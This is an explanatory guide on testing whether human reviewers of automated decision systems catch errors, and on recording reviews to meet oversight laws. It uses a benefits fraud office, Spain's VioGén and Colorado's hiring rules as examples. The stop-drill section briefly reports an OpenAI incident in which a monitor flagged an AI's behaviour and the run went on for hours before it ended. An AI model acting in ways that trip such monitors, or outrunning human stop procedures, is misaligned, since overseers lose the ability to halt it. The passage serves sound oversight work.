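Feedback is a better incentive. If investigators tell the officer what happened to the claims she referred, she learns from her mistakes and can see that her work matters. Working conditions matter too. The EDPS describes content moderators who judge violent material within seconds, often without psychological support, and argues that good oversight depends partly on stable contracts, fair pay and healthy hours.

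Rotating reviewers is more debatable. The legal scholar Johann Laux, whose proposals the EDPS summarises, recommends term limits or rotation for supervisors so that they don't become too close to the provider or institution they oversee. But the office would regularly lose its most experienced reviewers, who are generally harder to mislead. It could instead keep the reviewers in place and rotate the person who audits their reviews.

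Poor incentives are easiest to recognise when the reviewer's ability isn't in doubt. If an officer spots the back pay in every training file but refers the same kind of claim to an investigator on a busy Friday, more training won't help. Her manager should look at what she loses by clearing the claim.

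## Testing whether the oversight works

An office can train its reviewers, shorten their queue and promise not to punish reasoned overrides, and still not know whether the reviewers catch errors. Few oversight rules require it to find out.

OMB's M-25-21 tells US agencies to monitor high-impact AI through testing and "periodic human review", where feasible. This monitoring is meant to find problems in how the AI performs, not to test the reviewers. The memorandum separately requires agencies to assess the people who operate the system, but it sets no method or pass mark.

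Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to monitor how a high-risk system operates, using the provider's instructions. According to VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, the tasks under this paragraph include suspending the system when risks or malfunctions arise. An office that counts the software's errors every month is monitoring it, even if its reviewers correct none of those errors.

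A draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, may go further. Oversight was originally planned for prEN 18229-1, but that document now covers only logging, as its Slovenian edition, SIST's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), shows. The German edition of prEN 18229-3, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for comment until 7 October 2026. It has a clause called "Testing for automation bias", separate from the one on making people aware of that bias. Article 14 mainly binds providers, so a provider could perhaps meet such a clause with its own test users. The office would still need to test its own staff under its own workload.

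| Source | Tests the system | Tests the reviewers | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21, ongoing monitoring | Yes | No | On US agencies |
| M-25-21, training and assessment | No | Yes, by any method | On US agencies |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Yes | No | From December 2027 at the earliest |
| AESIA's guide | Yes | Yes, with deliberate errors | No |
| prEN 18229-3 | Partly | Yes, for automation bias | No, and still a draft |

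Bauer reads Article 14 as requiring that a person be *able* to override the system and argues that a regulator can verify this no better than a client can. He expects that, until late 2027, contracts will determine whether the human safeguard is real, if anything does. An office that pays another company to review its cases could therefore write a test into the contract.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments on reviewers. A checklist is cheap, but an office can tick "reviewers have received training" even if those reviewers catch no errors. Experiments measure what reviewers do, but they are expensive and need specialists, and their results may not apply to other workplaces. One of the paper's proposals is to run an experiment when the checklist result is unclear. This seems too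 lenient for high-impact decisions, because a checklist is most misleading when it gives a clear pass.

A simulation of US food benefits suggests that testing reviewers matters as much as testing the software. In the simulation, reported in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), 21 jurisdictions reached the target when reviewers corrected every real error the AI flagged, but only 17 did when they corrected 60% of them. Lowering the AI's detection rate from 100% to 60% had the same effect. These rates are assumptions, so they don't show how well real reviewers perform.

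### Override rates

AESIA recommends recording both the system's proposal and the reviewer's decision. An office needs both to calculate an override rate, though the rate doesn't show whether the overrides were right.

The override rate can still set an upper limit on the catch rate. The fraud office has 670 flags a week, of which 490 are wrong. If its officers override 10% of the flags, they clear 67. Even if all 67 overrides are correct, the officers have corrected only 14% of the wrong flags. If they had picked the 67 at random, they would have corrected 10%.

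A higher override rate isn't necessarily better. An officer who overrides 73% of the flags may be clearing the files that the system was right to flag, or clearing files at random.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a conceptual paper on software security, recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing. This is right over enough cases, but an officer who sees 50 outputs from a system that is 99.5% accurate has a 78% chance of seeing no errors to override.

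### The 95% agreement in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has assaulted his partner will do so again. An officer goes through a form with the woman, and a formula turns the answers into a risk score. Her protection depends on the score and ranges from occasional discreet checks to a guard on her house.

Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers leave the system's score unchanged 95% of the time. Eticas had no access to the system's data and took this figure from a 2014 study. The audit concludes that officers are delegating their judgement to the system.

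That may well be true, but the 95% doesn't prove it. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020), officers can raise the score by hand if they see a higher risk. Suppose they assess 1,000 women and raise 50 scores:

| Scores that were too low | Scores raised | Raised correctly | Agreement | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 95% | 100% |
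| 200 | 50 | 50 | 95% | 25% |
| 200 | 50 | 10 | 95% | 5% |

Officers in the first row are excellent and those in the last are nearly useless, but both groups agree with the system equally often. Eticas also takes the figure to mean that 95% of *officers* left the score alone, which is a different claim, since half the officers might never change a score while the other half change one in ten.

Other evidence suggests that some scores were too low. In Madrid in 2022, police accepted a "low risk" score for Lobna Hemid and sent her home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). According to a leaked document from 2014 described by AlgorithmWatch, of 15 women killed that year after reporting their attacker, 14 had a low or "non-specific" risk.

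These deaths don't give a catch rate either. The psychologist in charge of VioGén estimates that about one in 10,000 women who report are later killed. If most women are in the low-risk groups, many of the deaths may occur in those groups even when the scores are useful. The Star also credits the system with reducing repeat attacks overall.

When the police introduced a new version of the formula in March 2019, the number of high-risk cases almost doubled. Officers may have been leaving many scores that were too low uncorrected, or the new formula may be more cautious. To find out, the police could have had experienced officers reassess a random sample of the cases where the score was left unchanged, without seeing the scores.

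### Reviewing a sample again

The fraud office could do the same with its own decisions:

1. Separate last week's 67 overrides from the 603 flags that officers accepted.
2. Draw files at random from each group, for example every tenth accepted flag from a random starting point.
3. Hide the software's explanation and the first officer's decision.
4. Have a second officer decide each file.
5. Have a senior officer settle disagreements and check some of the files on which the two officers agreed.
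6. Scale the results up to the size of each group.

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a study of clinical AI, describes a similar method. Its annotators don't see the labels from the systems or an automated judge, and senior review also covers a random 10% of the items that wouldn't otherwise get it.

Scaling the samples up to all the files they represent can greatly change the estimated catch rate. Suppose the office re-reviews 30 overrides and finds that 27 were right, then re-reviews 60 accepted flags and finds that 43 were wrong. The officers seem to have corrected 27 of 70 wrong flags, or 39%. But each override in the sample represents about two files, and each accepted flag about ten. Scaled up, the officers corrected about 60 wrong flags and accepted 432, so their catch rate is only 12%.

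If the office had re-reviewed only the overrides, it would have found that 90% were right and missed the 432. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

The method's main weakness is that the second officer can also be wrong. In a pilot for *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, all ten annotators rated the same 50 errors to measure how much clinicians agree. The fraud office could have every officer judge the same 20 files. If the officers often disagree, the office needs clearer rules before it can say who made a mistake.

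Re-review is also slow, taking about 37 hours for 90 files, and may come too late for the claimant. It rarely finds uncommon errors. About two in 1,000 unflagged claims are fraudulent, so a sample of 60 would include no fraudulent claims about 88% of the time.

### Planting errors

With seeded cases, the office chooses the number of errors and knows the right answers. The US Transportation Security Administration similarly uses *threat image projection*, which adds fictitious weapons to live X-ray images at airports to measure how often screeners spot them, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). US clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions.

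Projection also gives screeners practice and feedback. Real weapons are rare, and a screener who misses one may never find out, but the software can alert her immediately when she misses a fictitious one.

In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching images for targets missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that when targets were rare, people could still distinguish them from other objects just as well but were less willing to report them. Several remedies failed, but short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback helped people keep reporting targets in later sessions where targets were rare and there was no feedback.

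A benefits office could seed cases as follows:

1. Take closed claims whose right outcome is known, such as successful appeals, and change the details so that each file belongs to an invented person.
2. Include both wrong flags, which officers should clear, and right flags, which they should refer.
3. Give the answers to someone outside the review team.
4. Add the files to the ordinary queue, a few each week.
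5. Intercept each decision before it has any effect.
6. Tell the officer afterwards which file was planted and what the right answer was.

Seeded errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Ghanem proposes a ratio that can measure this difference. It is the rate at which reviewers miss the system's own errors, divided by the rate at which they miss independently seeded errors. Suppose officers miss 38% of the seeded errors, but a second review shows that they miss 57% of the software's own errors. The ratio is 1.5, so the seeded test makes the officers look better than they are. The office should then write harder test cases, preferably based on errors that officers really missed.

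Officers may also learn to recognise seeded cases. If every seeded file involves back pay, they will soon clear all files with back pay, including fraudulent ones. Ghanem advises keeping test sets protected and rotating them. The office can occasionally ask officers which files they think were seeded. If they usually guess right, the office needs seeded files that are harder to recognise.

What a test covers depends on where the office plants the errors. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. A planted flag tests only the officer, while a planted claim also tests the software because it goes through the software first. If the software flags 90% of fraudulent claims and officers refer 90% of those, the office catches only 81% of the fraudulent claims.

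Some errors are hard to plant. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that can't all be met at once, so there may be no agreed right answer. The office can still plant pairs of files that differ only in a detail such as the claimant's name. If officers clear one file of each pair noticeably more often, something is wrong under almost any definition of fairness.

### Keeping seeded cases away from real people

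AESIA's restriction of its forced-error mode to test environments is sensible, because the software itself produces the wrong outputs and one of them could concern a real family. A planted file about an invented person is safer, and it shows how officers behave when they don't know they are being tested. The office still needs some precautions:

- *Never alter a real claimant's file*, even briefly.
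- *Block planted file numbers in the systems that send letters, pay benefits and alert investigators.* Test the block before planting the first file.
- *Account for every planted file at the end of each day.* If one is missing, stop seeding until someone finds it.
- *Keep planted files out of official statistics* and out of any data the provider uses to improve the software.
- *Add staff time.* If a file takes 16 minutes on average, 16 planted files take about four hours a week, and real claimants shouldn't have to wait longer because of them.
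- *Tell officers that the office plants cases*, though not which ones, and that it won't punish anyone for a single miss.

An office that can't guarantee the block should use a test environment and accept that its officers will probably be more careful there than usual.

### What 62 out of 100 means

Suppose the fraud office sorts its flags by difficulty and doubles its staff to six officers, so that they have time to check all 670. It then plants 100 wrong flags, and the officers clear 62. Their catch rate in the test is 62%, but another 100 files would probably give a slightly different result. The margin of error for a catch rate *p* measured on *n* cases is roughly

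1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

The margin of error here is about 10 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 52% to 72%. With only 20 seeded cases, the margin would be about 21 points, so the office couldn't tell whether its officers caught about 40% or about 80% of wrong flags.

Even 100 cases are too few to show small changes. If the officers catch 52 of the next 100, their performance may have dropped, but chance could also explain the difference. The test is also too small to rank individual officers. Each sees about 17 files, so each officer's margin of error is around 23 points.

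Since an officer could get a perfect catch rate by clearing every flag, the office also plants 100 *right* flags, and the officers wrongly dismiss 10. *Signal detection theory* combines the two rates in a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which shows how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart:

d′ = *z*(62%) − *z*(10%) = 0.31 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.59

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. If an officer can't tell wrong flags from right ones, d′ is 0, and it increases the better she can distinguish them.

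| Officer | Wrong flags cleared | Right flags cleared | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 10% | 1.59 |
| B | 80% | 23% | 1.58 |
| C | 62% | 62% | 0 |

Officers A and B are about equally good at telling the files apart, but B is more willing to clear a flag. If the office wants A to clear more flags, it should change its guidance on when to clear them. Officer C has the same catch rate as A but is only guessing, so C needs better information or training. The people in Wolfe's experiments had a problem like A's, because they could see the targets but were too reluctant to report them.

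The measure assumes that the evidence for both kinds of file follows similar bell curves, which is only approximately true. It also has a margin of error of about 0.4 either way with 100 files of each kind. It counts both kinds of mistake as equally informative, so the office must still decide which matters more. At these rates, officers would wrongly refer 186 honest claimants and dismiss 18 fraudulent claims each week.

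### Timing data

Review times are easy to collect. The office logs when an officer opens a file, which documents she opens and when she decides, then compares the time she took with the time a careful officer needs. Ghanem also suggests tracking the length of the queue.

Very short review times can prove that the review failed. Nobody can read three payslips in four seconds, and an officer who never opened the payslips can't have checked them. Long times prove much less, since an officer may have left the file open over lunch. If officers learn that their manager checks the times, some will leave files open on purpose.

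Short review times are also ambiguous because some files are quick to check. The office should compare each officer's times on similar files and check whether she misses more seeded errors when she works faster. If she catches the same share at eight minutes as at 25, the office may have overestimated how long the check takes.

### Stop drills

A drill tests whether someone can stop the system in time. In one scenario, the fraud software suddenly flags every hotel worker in town:

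1. Run the scenario on a copy of the system, or with invented claimants, without telling the officers on duty.
2. Record when someone notices, when she decides to stop the software, and when it stops.
3. Check that it reached a safe state. Payments should continue, and no letters should still be waiting to go out.
4. Restart it and see how long the backlog takes to clear.
5. Repeat the drill when the usual manager is away.

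Recording the times separately shows where the delay is. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an AI's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run didn't end for another 2.5 hours. OpenAI would have done extremely well in a drill that only measured how quickly someone responded to the alert. In an office where 17 flags an hour each froze a payment, the same delay would affect about 42 more people.

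An announced drill tests the stop button but not whether anyone notices the problem. A drill on a copy of the system may also miss faults, because the copy may stop cleanly even if the live system would keep sending data to the payment system. The office should occasionally stop the live system, at a quiet time and with a manager ready to restart it.

### How often to test

Langer and colleagues note that it is unclear how often organisations should repeat these tests. A reasonable schedule for the fraud office might be:

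| Test | When |
|---|---|
| 100 wrong and 100 right flags in a test environment | Before launch |
| Override rates and review times | Every week |
| Eight wrong and eight right flags in the live queue | Every week, with a full analysis every 13 weeks |
| Re-review of 90 files | Every month |
| Stop drill | Twice a year, once without warning |

The weekly seeded cases add up to 104 of each kind in a quarter, enough for a margin of error of about 10 points. They can also give early warning of a problem. If the true catch rate is 62%, officers will by chance catch two or fewer of the eight wrong flags in about 4% of weeks, or about twice a year. They will catch one or none in only about 0.6% of weeks, or about once every three years, so the office should investigate at once if that happens.

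The oversight needs a new test immediately after anything that reopens the decision to automate, such as a new software version or a heavier caseload. It also needs one immediately after a screen redesign, the arrival of several new reviewers, an unexplained change in the override rate, or a serious error that a reviewer misses.

### When reviewers fail the test

The office should set a minimum catch rate before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever it gets. None of the rules specifies one. If the minimum is 60%, a result of 62 out of 100 is a weak pass, because the true rate could easily be 55%. The officers would need to catch about 70 for the office to be fairly confident that the true rate is above 60%.

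What to do next depends on how serious the failure is and what caused it:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| One officer misses one seeded case | Show her the file the same day, and take no further action |
| Officers keep missing one type of error, such as a renamed employer | Add it to their sheet of limits, retrain them and test them on 20 new files |
| They catch errors in the test environment but not in live work | Reduce the queue, and look at targets and paperwork |
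| They catch errors alone but not after seeing the software's answer | Have them decide before they see it |
| The overall catch rate is below the minimum | Have a second officer read every referral, and re-review earlier decisions |
| d′ is close to zero, or nobody can stop the system in time | Stop using the flags until a new test shows that the problem is solved |

Testing officers without the software, as the fourth row requires, is worth doing regularly. Ghanem recommends measuring how many seeded errors reviewers catch unaided, because this shows whether they still have the skill. If they miss the errors both with and without the software, hiding its answer won't help.

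The last row applies even if the software is working as well as before, because the office chose to use it assuming that a person would catch its errors, and now knows that nobody does. M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet its minimum practices, and Article 26(5) will require EU deployers to suspend a system that presents a risk. If the officers have no real influence on the outcome, the decisions may also legally count as solely automated.

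A failed test also casts doubt on earlier decisions. If officers caught only 14% of wrong flags for a whole quarter, they referred about 5,500 honest claimants. The office should start by re-reviewing the cases of people who lost money, without waiting for them to appeal.

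## Proving the review was real and answering for errors

A high catch rate shows that an office's reviewers usually notice errors, but not that anyone read a particular candidate's file. The candidate, a regulator or a court will want to know whether someone did, and many employers in Colorado will soon have to prove that someone did.

On 19 November 2026, Colorado's attorney general adopted rules under SB 26-189, the state's law on consequential decisions. Staney (2026) quotes the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. Under Rule 6.2, a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person is "presumed to Materially Influence" a hiring decision if the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". So once a recruiter has seen a candidate's score, the state assumes the score mattered unless the employer proves otherwise.

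Material influence determines whether the law covers the decision. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The presumption doesn't mean that anyone discriminated.

Rule 6.3 gives an example. A hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption still applies, because she saw the scores while she was deciding, but she can probably rebut it if she has evidence of her review. If she hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, she can't. According to Staney, the employer needs evidence that the person who decided:

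- carried out "an independent review or analysis of substantial information, other than the ADMT output" (ADMT, or automated decision-making technology, is the law's term for the system);
- "had the time reasonably necessary" to do it;
- had the authority to conduct her own review;
- knew enough about the subject.

Evidence that the employer decided against the output also counts, but it will seldom help with a complaint, because most people who complain were rejected, and most of those will have had low scores. In the August draft, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the presumption applied only if the output was consistent with the final outcome. In the version Staney quotes, the employer has to present a contrary decision as evidence, so it needs records of its overrides too.

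An employer could perhaps avoid the presumption by hiding the scores until the manager has recorded her decision. That would be good, because it would also prevent anchoring. Hiding the scores probably wouldn't work if the software had already removed half the candidates from her list.

In early December the new rules were adopted but not yet final, and a court order in xAI's challenge to the law suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Businesses also get 60 days to correct a violation. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) reports that this grace period is available until 2030 and excludes intentional or repeated violations.

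The attorney general's office has also told businesses that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this statement isn't binding. He asks for at least 12 months to comply and a narrower presumption.

An employer without records therefore probably runs little risk in January. But it can't create them later, because a manager who has to explain in 2028 why she rejected someone in 2027 won't remember which work samples she read.

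### What to write down

Kerry Thornhill, a master's student, made the same point to the attorney general in October. In her comment, published as Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, she asks for records, made at the time, of what the human decision-maker actually considered, and for reasons specific enough to challenge. An applicant who hears only that the employer considered "employment information" doesn't know what to look into, but she can check the count if the employer tells her that it found four months of relevant experience and wanted twelve.

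The table shows two records of the same decision, based on that example. A care home has rejected Ms K. for a job as night supervisor. The details are invented.

| Field | Useful record | Empty record |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Reject, 9 February 2027, 14:20 | Reject |
| Decided by | R. Ortiz, care manager, who can hire or reject without approval | HR team |
| System and output | Version 3.1: score 41, "reject", 4 months' relevant experience | Score 41 |
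| When she saw the output | After reading the application | During review |
| Other evidence | CV, reference from Hill House, call to the referee at 14:05 | Full application |
| Time spent | 22 minutes | Adequate |
| What the system missed | 5 months of night shifts, listed under "volunteering" | Nothing |
| Reason | 9 months' experience; we require 12 because the supervisor works alone | Does not meet requirements |
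| What would change the outcome | Proof of 3 more months | Not applicable |

The manager agreed with the software in both records, so an override rate would count them the same. But the manager could have written the useful record only by opening the file or making it up, and a stranger could check it by phoning the referee. That record also helps Ms K., who can send proof of another three months or argue that twelve is too many.

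Thornhill distinguishes the factors behind a system's output from the organisation's reasons for acting on it. Here the software counted four months and the manager counted nine, so the care home should give Ms K. the manager's figure. If its letter copied the software's reason, she might prove that she had done the volunteering and then find that it made no difference.

Nine fields are a lot to fill in for every application. Software can record the version, the output, the times and which documents the manager opened, so she only has to write a line on what the system missed and a line on her reason. She should write both herself, because if a language model drafts them, the records may look excellent even when no review took place.

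Once the high-risk duties of the EU AI Act apply, deployers will have to keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months. These logs aren't enough to prove that a review was real, because they can show that Ortiz had the reference open for three minutes but not what she concluded from it.

The record also has to support the letter the organisation sends. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required employers to describe what the system and any human reviewers had contributed to an adverse decision. An applicant's credit score and length of employment would have been acceptable reasons, but "internal standards or policies" would not. A deployer that couldn't explain how the system had influenced the decision would have been in breach. Later drafts replaced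 this one, but an office that can't meet its standard will struggle to rebut a presumption.

European employers also have reasons to keep such records. Uber lost its case in Amsterdam largely because it couldn't prove what its reviewers had contributed. The European Data Protection Board also plans a coordinated 2027 enforcement action on recruitment, in which national regulators investigate the subject in their own countries and then pool their findings. An employer that kept only its candidates' scores would have little to show these regulators.

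### Review after the decision

People who receive a bad decision can often ask for someone to review it. That review comes too late for an automated decision to count as a human one, but it may be their only way to get a mistake corrected.

| Rule | Which decisions | What she can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Solely automated decisions that rely on a contract or on consent | Human intervention, and a chance to give her view and contest the decision |
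| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Solely automated significant decisions | The same, plus information about the decision |
| M-25-21 | Decisions using US agencies' high-impact AI | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Adverse decisions that a system materially influenced | Human review and reconsideration, if commercially reasonable |

(If a decision relies on an EU or national law instead of a contract or consent, that law has to provide the safeguards.)

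Under the two European rules, an office that wrongly believes its reviewers make the decisions won't offer these rights, as the ICO found with recruiters. The people whose cases it rubber-stamped then go without the rights, though they need them most. The two American rules avoid this problem because they also cover decisions that a person made with a system's advice.

California's privacy regulations, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, resemble the European rules in this respect. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the California rules don't apply if a person who understands the output analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Where they do apply, the business must let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to someone who can overturn the result. An exception covers some hiring tools that only assess whether candidates can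 do the job.

The speed of a review matters as much as the right to one. Under Colorado's adopted rules, as Staney reports them, an employer has 30 days to send a rejected candidate its disclosure. If she asks for human review, it has 10 days to confirm and 45 to finish. If the disclosure arrives on day 30, she replies that day, and the 45 days run from her request, she may not hear until day 75, when somebody else has probably started the job. Someone whose benefits have stopped could lose her home in that time. Thornhill therefore asks for protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending. A benefits office could provide this by continuing payments.

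The information the second reviewer looks at matters even more. If she sees only the score that the first reviewer saw, her review is not an independent check. Suppose the care home's software ignores volunteering and wrongly scores 100 applicants as inexperienced. The first manager goes by the scores and rejects all 100. A second manager who sees only those scores can't tell which applicants have worked nights for a charity, so she will reject them too, however careful she is. If she opens the CVs and notices the volunteering in 60 of them, those 60 people get another chance.

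Seeing the first manager's decision could make things worse, because two people now seem to agree. One sample disclosure in Colorado's August draft states that "two human reviewers" examined the decision not to promote an employee, but not whether either of them read anything except the system's recommendation.

Under Colorado's adopted rules, AI "may not assist" in the later review. This stops an employer from answering a complaint about one score with another score, but it would achieve little if the reviewer began by reading the original score. She should start with the documents and the candidate's objection, and she shouldn't report to the person whose decision she is reviewing.

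### When a public official signs

In England, a public official who signs a decision on a computer's advice also has an older duty to gather the relevant information. In 1976 the education secretary ordered Tameside council, near Manchester, to carry out a plan for comprehensive schools that its newly elected councillors had dropped. He could do this only if he was satisfied that the council was acting unreasonably. The House of Lords held the order unlawful. Lord Diplock wrote that a court must decide whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information".

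The argument for applying this *Tameside* duty to AI is that Parliament gave the decision to the official, so the official has to make the inquiries the decision requires. A score may measure something other than what the official must decide under the statute, or leave out something the statute makes relevant. An official who signs without finding out what the score covers hasn't taken reasonable steps, and a court can set the decision aside.

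Suppose the legal test is whether a woman can afford her rent *now*, and the software compares her declared income with last year's payroll. A housing officer who refuses her because the two figures differ has not applied that test. His decision would be unlawful even though he had full authority and sincerely agreed with the output. Unlike Article 22, the duty to apply the legal test doesn't depend on showing that the decision was solely automated.

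But the duty is weaker than it sounds. Officials rely on advice all the time, and no minister could check every figure in a briefing. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court confirmed that the public body decides how far to inquire. A court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought the inquiry sufficient. A court would probably accept an officer's reliance on well-tested software in a routine case. It would be much less likely to do so if a payslip in the file contradicted the output, or if the officer's own training materials warned that the software mishandles overtime.

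Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights went further in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. According to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the committee concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop isn't enough. The reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need time and authority.

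*Tameside* doesn't require this kind of independence, since an official who has made proper inquiries may adopt the advice. A suggested answer strongly affected even experienced radiologists, so the committee's standard is very hard to meet if the reviewer sees the output first. If the government accepted the standard, offices would have good reason to let reviewers decide before seeing the output. For now the standard is only a recommendation, as are the committee's proposals for an AI bill and an independent statutory oversight body.

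### Who takes the blame

A good record has a drawback for Ortiz, because it puts her name next to the mistake. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for the risk this creates. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, Elish argues, the nearest person may absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

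One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the early blame fell on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but a control room light indicated that it was closed. The light actually showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators did make serious mistakes, but the light had misled them about the valve's position, which was what they most needed to know.

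A 2025 paper by Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, offers a way to look beyond the nearest person. It classifies failures of human review by where they arise, and argues that many are outside the reviewer's control. Suppose Ms K. in fact had 14 months' experience and the care home was wrong to reject her. The paper's five categories would lead to quite different explanations:

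| Where it went wrong | What might have happened | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | The software ignored volunteering | The provider |
| The workflow | Ortiz had 60 applications to read that afternoon | Her manager |
| The interface | The screen cut off the second page of the CV | The provider, or whoever set up the screen |
| The person | Ortiz had the page and the time but didn't read it | Ortiz |
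| Outside circumstances | A former employer gave the wrong dates | Perhaps nobody at the care home |

Several of these may be true at once. If the software ignored volunteering and Ortiz also skipped the page, blaming only her means the software could make the same mistake with the next applicant.

The law usually holds organisations responsible, not reviewers. The Dutch regulator, for example, fined Uber, not its staff. In discrimination cases under Colorado law, the developer and the deployer share liability according to fault, as 葉 reports, and the developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended. An employer could therefore be solely liable if it uses a ranking as a shortlist when the ranking was meant only to set the order in which applications are read. These rules don't stop the employer from disciplining the manager who rejected the applicant.

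There is still a serious case for holding individuals accountable. People take more care when they expect to explain themselves. In a flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000, participants who were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation-bias errors than those who weren't. If no individual is accountable, everyone can blame the system. Michigan's review of its computer-only fraud findings, for instance, named nobody who had approved them.

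But it matters what people are accountable for. Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review of the psychology research found that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people know in advance that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed person whose opinion they don't know. Blame for a bad outcome can instead lead people to choose whichever decision protects them. A benefits officer who expects trouble only when she clears a fraudster will refer everyone, and one who expects trouble only when she contradicts the software will agree with it.

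So it seems fair for Ortiz to answer for whether she read the file and gave an honest reason, provided she had the time. Her manager should answer for the 60 applications, and whoever signed for the software should answer for buying something that ignores volunteering. Ortiz can't bear responsibility for that flaw, because nobody told her about it. Crick cites a similar principle from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who hold that a system's behaviour should be traceable to people who understand their role and can bear responsibility for it.

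Johann Laux, in his work on *institutionalised distrust*, assumes that reviewers will sometimes fail, whatever their employer promises or threatens. Democracies limit terms of office, divide powers, publish decisions and let courts overturn them, rather than relying on finding trustworthy politicians. Laux derives six principles for human oversight from this tradition: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence, justiciability and accountability, and transparency.

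For the care home, justification could mean that managers give written reasons. Limited competence could mean that whoever chose the software doesn't also judge complaints about it. Justiciability would require a way to take a complaint outside the care home, such as to a tribunal. Publishing how often complaints succeed would make the process more transparent and cost almost nothing.

Collective decisions are harder to get right. A panel of three depends less on one tired manager, but each member may assume that the other two have read the CV. The care home could have each member note, before the panel meets, which documents she has opened. If all three notes list only the score, the chair can send the members back to the file.
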